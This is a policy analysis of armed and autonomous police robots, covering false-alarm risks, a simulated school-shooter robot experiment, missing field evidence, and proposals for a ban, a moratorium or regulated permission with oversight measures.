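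Even with the setting in place, approval may not be enough. Suppose the patrol robot scans 2,000 people a day for attackers. One encounter in a million involves an attacker, and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000. In 500 days, the robot encounters one attacker and raises about 1,000 false alarms. If supervisors approve the spray in 5% of the false alarms, the robot sprays 50 innocent people for every attacker it encounters, and automation bias could easily raise that 5%.

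A remotely controlled robot that police send only after a call for help would probably do much better, because a larger share of the people it meets are dangerous. Some callers will still mistake a lighter for a gun.

A promise that a police robot will follow strict rules is more reliable if the robot is autonomous than if a person controls it remotely, because software enforces the rules and engineers can test that software. But the robot may still mistake a peaceful person for an attacker, and anyone who can rewrite the software can delete the rules, including any that make the robot refuse unlawful orders.

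Isaacs and colleagues want a firm ban on autonomous weapons in policing. They worry that malfunctions could kill innocent people, and they expect immunity to leave serious harm without a remedy. In a 2016 article, the ACLU was open to remote-controlled lethal force in rare cases but treated fully autonomous force as a separate issue that the country was far from ready to consider.

### An experiment with simulated school shooters

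*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) tested whether unarmed robots could distract an attacker. The experiment involved 150 men, mostly young, in five groups of 30. Each played a school shooter in a virtual copy of Columbine High School and had five minutes to shoot as many simulated people as possible.

In four of the groups, two autonomous robots, one on each floor, tried to interfere with the shooter. They either followed him from five metres away or raced to where software predicted he would be five seconds later. Some also used a siren and flashing lights, with or without smoke.

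| Robots' behaviour | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| No robots | 35.2 |
| Move in front of the shooter | 32.1 |
| Move in front, with siren and lights | 29.2 |
| Move in front, with siren, lights and smoke | 18.8 |
| Follow at a distance, with siren, lights and smoke | 24.8 |

The most effective combination reduced the number of victims by 46.6% compared with no robots. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the group averages and their spread, is about 9 to 24 fewer victims. When McClurg pooled all the robot groups, the reduction was 25.5%, but the *p*-value after correction for multiple comparisons was 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

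Smoke seems to have accounted for most of the reduction. Adding it to the siren and lights cut the average from 29.2 to 18.8. Robots that moved in front of the shooter did better than those that kept their distance, but this difference could be due to chance.

The simulated robots had big advantages over real ones. They always knew where the shooter was, as if from perfect security cameras, and had no faulty sensors or delays. They moved 30% faster than he walked. The simulated students followed scripts, and McClurg leaves the question of whether smoke would slow their escape to later research. A real attacker might also learn to ignore the robots or destroy them. The comparison with the group without robots may be less reliable than it looks, because the paper describes that group in one place as part of the study and in another as coming from an earlier study.

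The experiment doesn't support arming robots, because none of its robots carried a weapon. If the result were the same in real buildings, it would be a reason to try sirens and smoke before pepper spray or ramming. McClurg imagines using robots that already work in a school, such as cleaning robots, and warns of false alarms, pranks and robots that get in the way of rescuers.

### Missing field data

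Evidence from real police work is mainly from single incidents, such as those in Dallas and Lubbock. They show that police can stop someone with a robot, but not how often operators would choose the wrong target or whether fewer people would die overall. Isaacs told Governing that armed robots might be appropriate in some scenario, but that "the evidence isn't there" yet.

Manufacturers' figures are a poor substitute for independent research. Knightscope claimed that its patrol robots reduced crime reports by 46% and raised arrests by 27% in Huntington Park, California, but Isaacs and colleagues note that the local police chief admitted there were few examples of arrests made because of the robot.

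One year with fewer police shootings would prove little. In a city where police normally shoot ten people a year, there would be five or fewer shootings by chance in about 7% of years. If armed robots halved the number, three years of data would be much more convincing, because 15 or fewer shootings when 30 were expected would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time. Researchers would still need to compare the city with similar ones without armed robots, in case shootings had fallen everywhere.

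### A ban, a moratorium or permission

EFF wants a full ban that would cover remote-controlled robots as well as autonomous ones. Stanley would also forbid robots to push, nudge or press people, which would rule out what happened in Lubbock.

Federal law prohibits dangerous weapons on drones, and Isaacs and colleagues counted seven states that had addressed armed drones by 2023. Guariglia (2026) writes in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that many lawmakers and residents are realising that no laws protect them from armed police drones and robots. That is too sweeping for drones but close to the truth for ground robots.

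Bills that restrict armed robots differ in what they cover. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended a New York City bill as a model because it prohibited police from using armed robots or threatening people with them. A newer bill would make the New York police's own policy against arming robots law, but would not cover drones, according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*.

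The Massachusetts House voted 155 to 1 for a bill that would ban weaponised robots but let police use robots in emergencies with imminent threats and let the state's attorney general grant waivers. Mondaq reported in June 2026 that the Senate was considering the bill. Some proposals are stricter, such as a Montana bill whose ban would cover everyone, including local police, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*.

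A full ban would also forbid the rare use of force that might save someone. Isaacs and colleagues warn that if police had to leave a robot unused while many people died, public anger could lead to hasty deregulation. They cite the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh, who expects police to resist any ban once criminals use armed robots, but reply that this argument makes sense only if an armed police robot could disable the criminal's robot. Legislators could allow that and still ban force against people.

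The Policing Project, where Isaacs works, prefers a moratorium that would bar police from arming robots for use against people, using robots in ways likely to injure anyone, or physically threatening people with them. The project thinks weak oversight and legal immunity currently make robotic force too risky, and it wants more research. One option is to keep the moratorium until a task force has studied existing products, public opinion and the safeguards police would need. The task force might also propose removing immunity when reckless or negligent conduct with an armed robot injures someone.

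The proposal doesn't specify what evidence would justify ending the moratorium. Legislators should set that standard in advance, for example by requiring evidence of fewer deaths without an increase in the total use of force. Otherwise, a task force could recommend armed robots after a few impressive demonstrations.

Isaacs and colleagues also describe rules for places that decide to permit armed robots, though they don't recommend permitting them. Police would have to try harder to calm a situation than they do when officers are in danger. Legislators could allow robotic force only where it replaces lethal force with weaker force. The weapon would stay locked until a supervisor approved its use and certified that the use met the rules. Independent reviewers would publish a report on every use.

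Policing Project's *Accountability* proposes further measures for police robots in general. Operators' commands would be logged automatically, and officials such as a state attorney general would audit the police. A public agency or standards body would set minimum physical safety requirements, and independent testers would check that robots met them. Manufacturers would have to be able to disable robots that police used unlawfully. Because this creates another way to override a robot, it should let the manufacturer do only one thing, which is to switch the robot off safely.

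Each approach requires an assessor to show something different:

| Approach | What the assessor would have to show |
|---|---|
| Full ban | No robot or drone carries a weapon, and police have not used one to hit, pin or threaten anyone |
| Moratorium | The same while it lasts, then evidence from research that the benefits outweigh the extra force |
| Permission | The weapon is safe for bystanders, operators identify the right target, supervisors reject bad requests, and outsiders learn of every use and waiver |

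A full ban is the easiest to check, because inspectors can look for weapons and compare incident reports with video. Permission is much harder to check. For example, a reviewer enforcing the rule about replacing lethal force must decide whether an officer would otherwise have had to shoot, and the police can easily claim this afterwards. The supervisor should therefore have to record the reasons before unlocking the weapon. A city that permitted armed robots today would have to collect most of its evidence from real uses of force against its residents.
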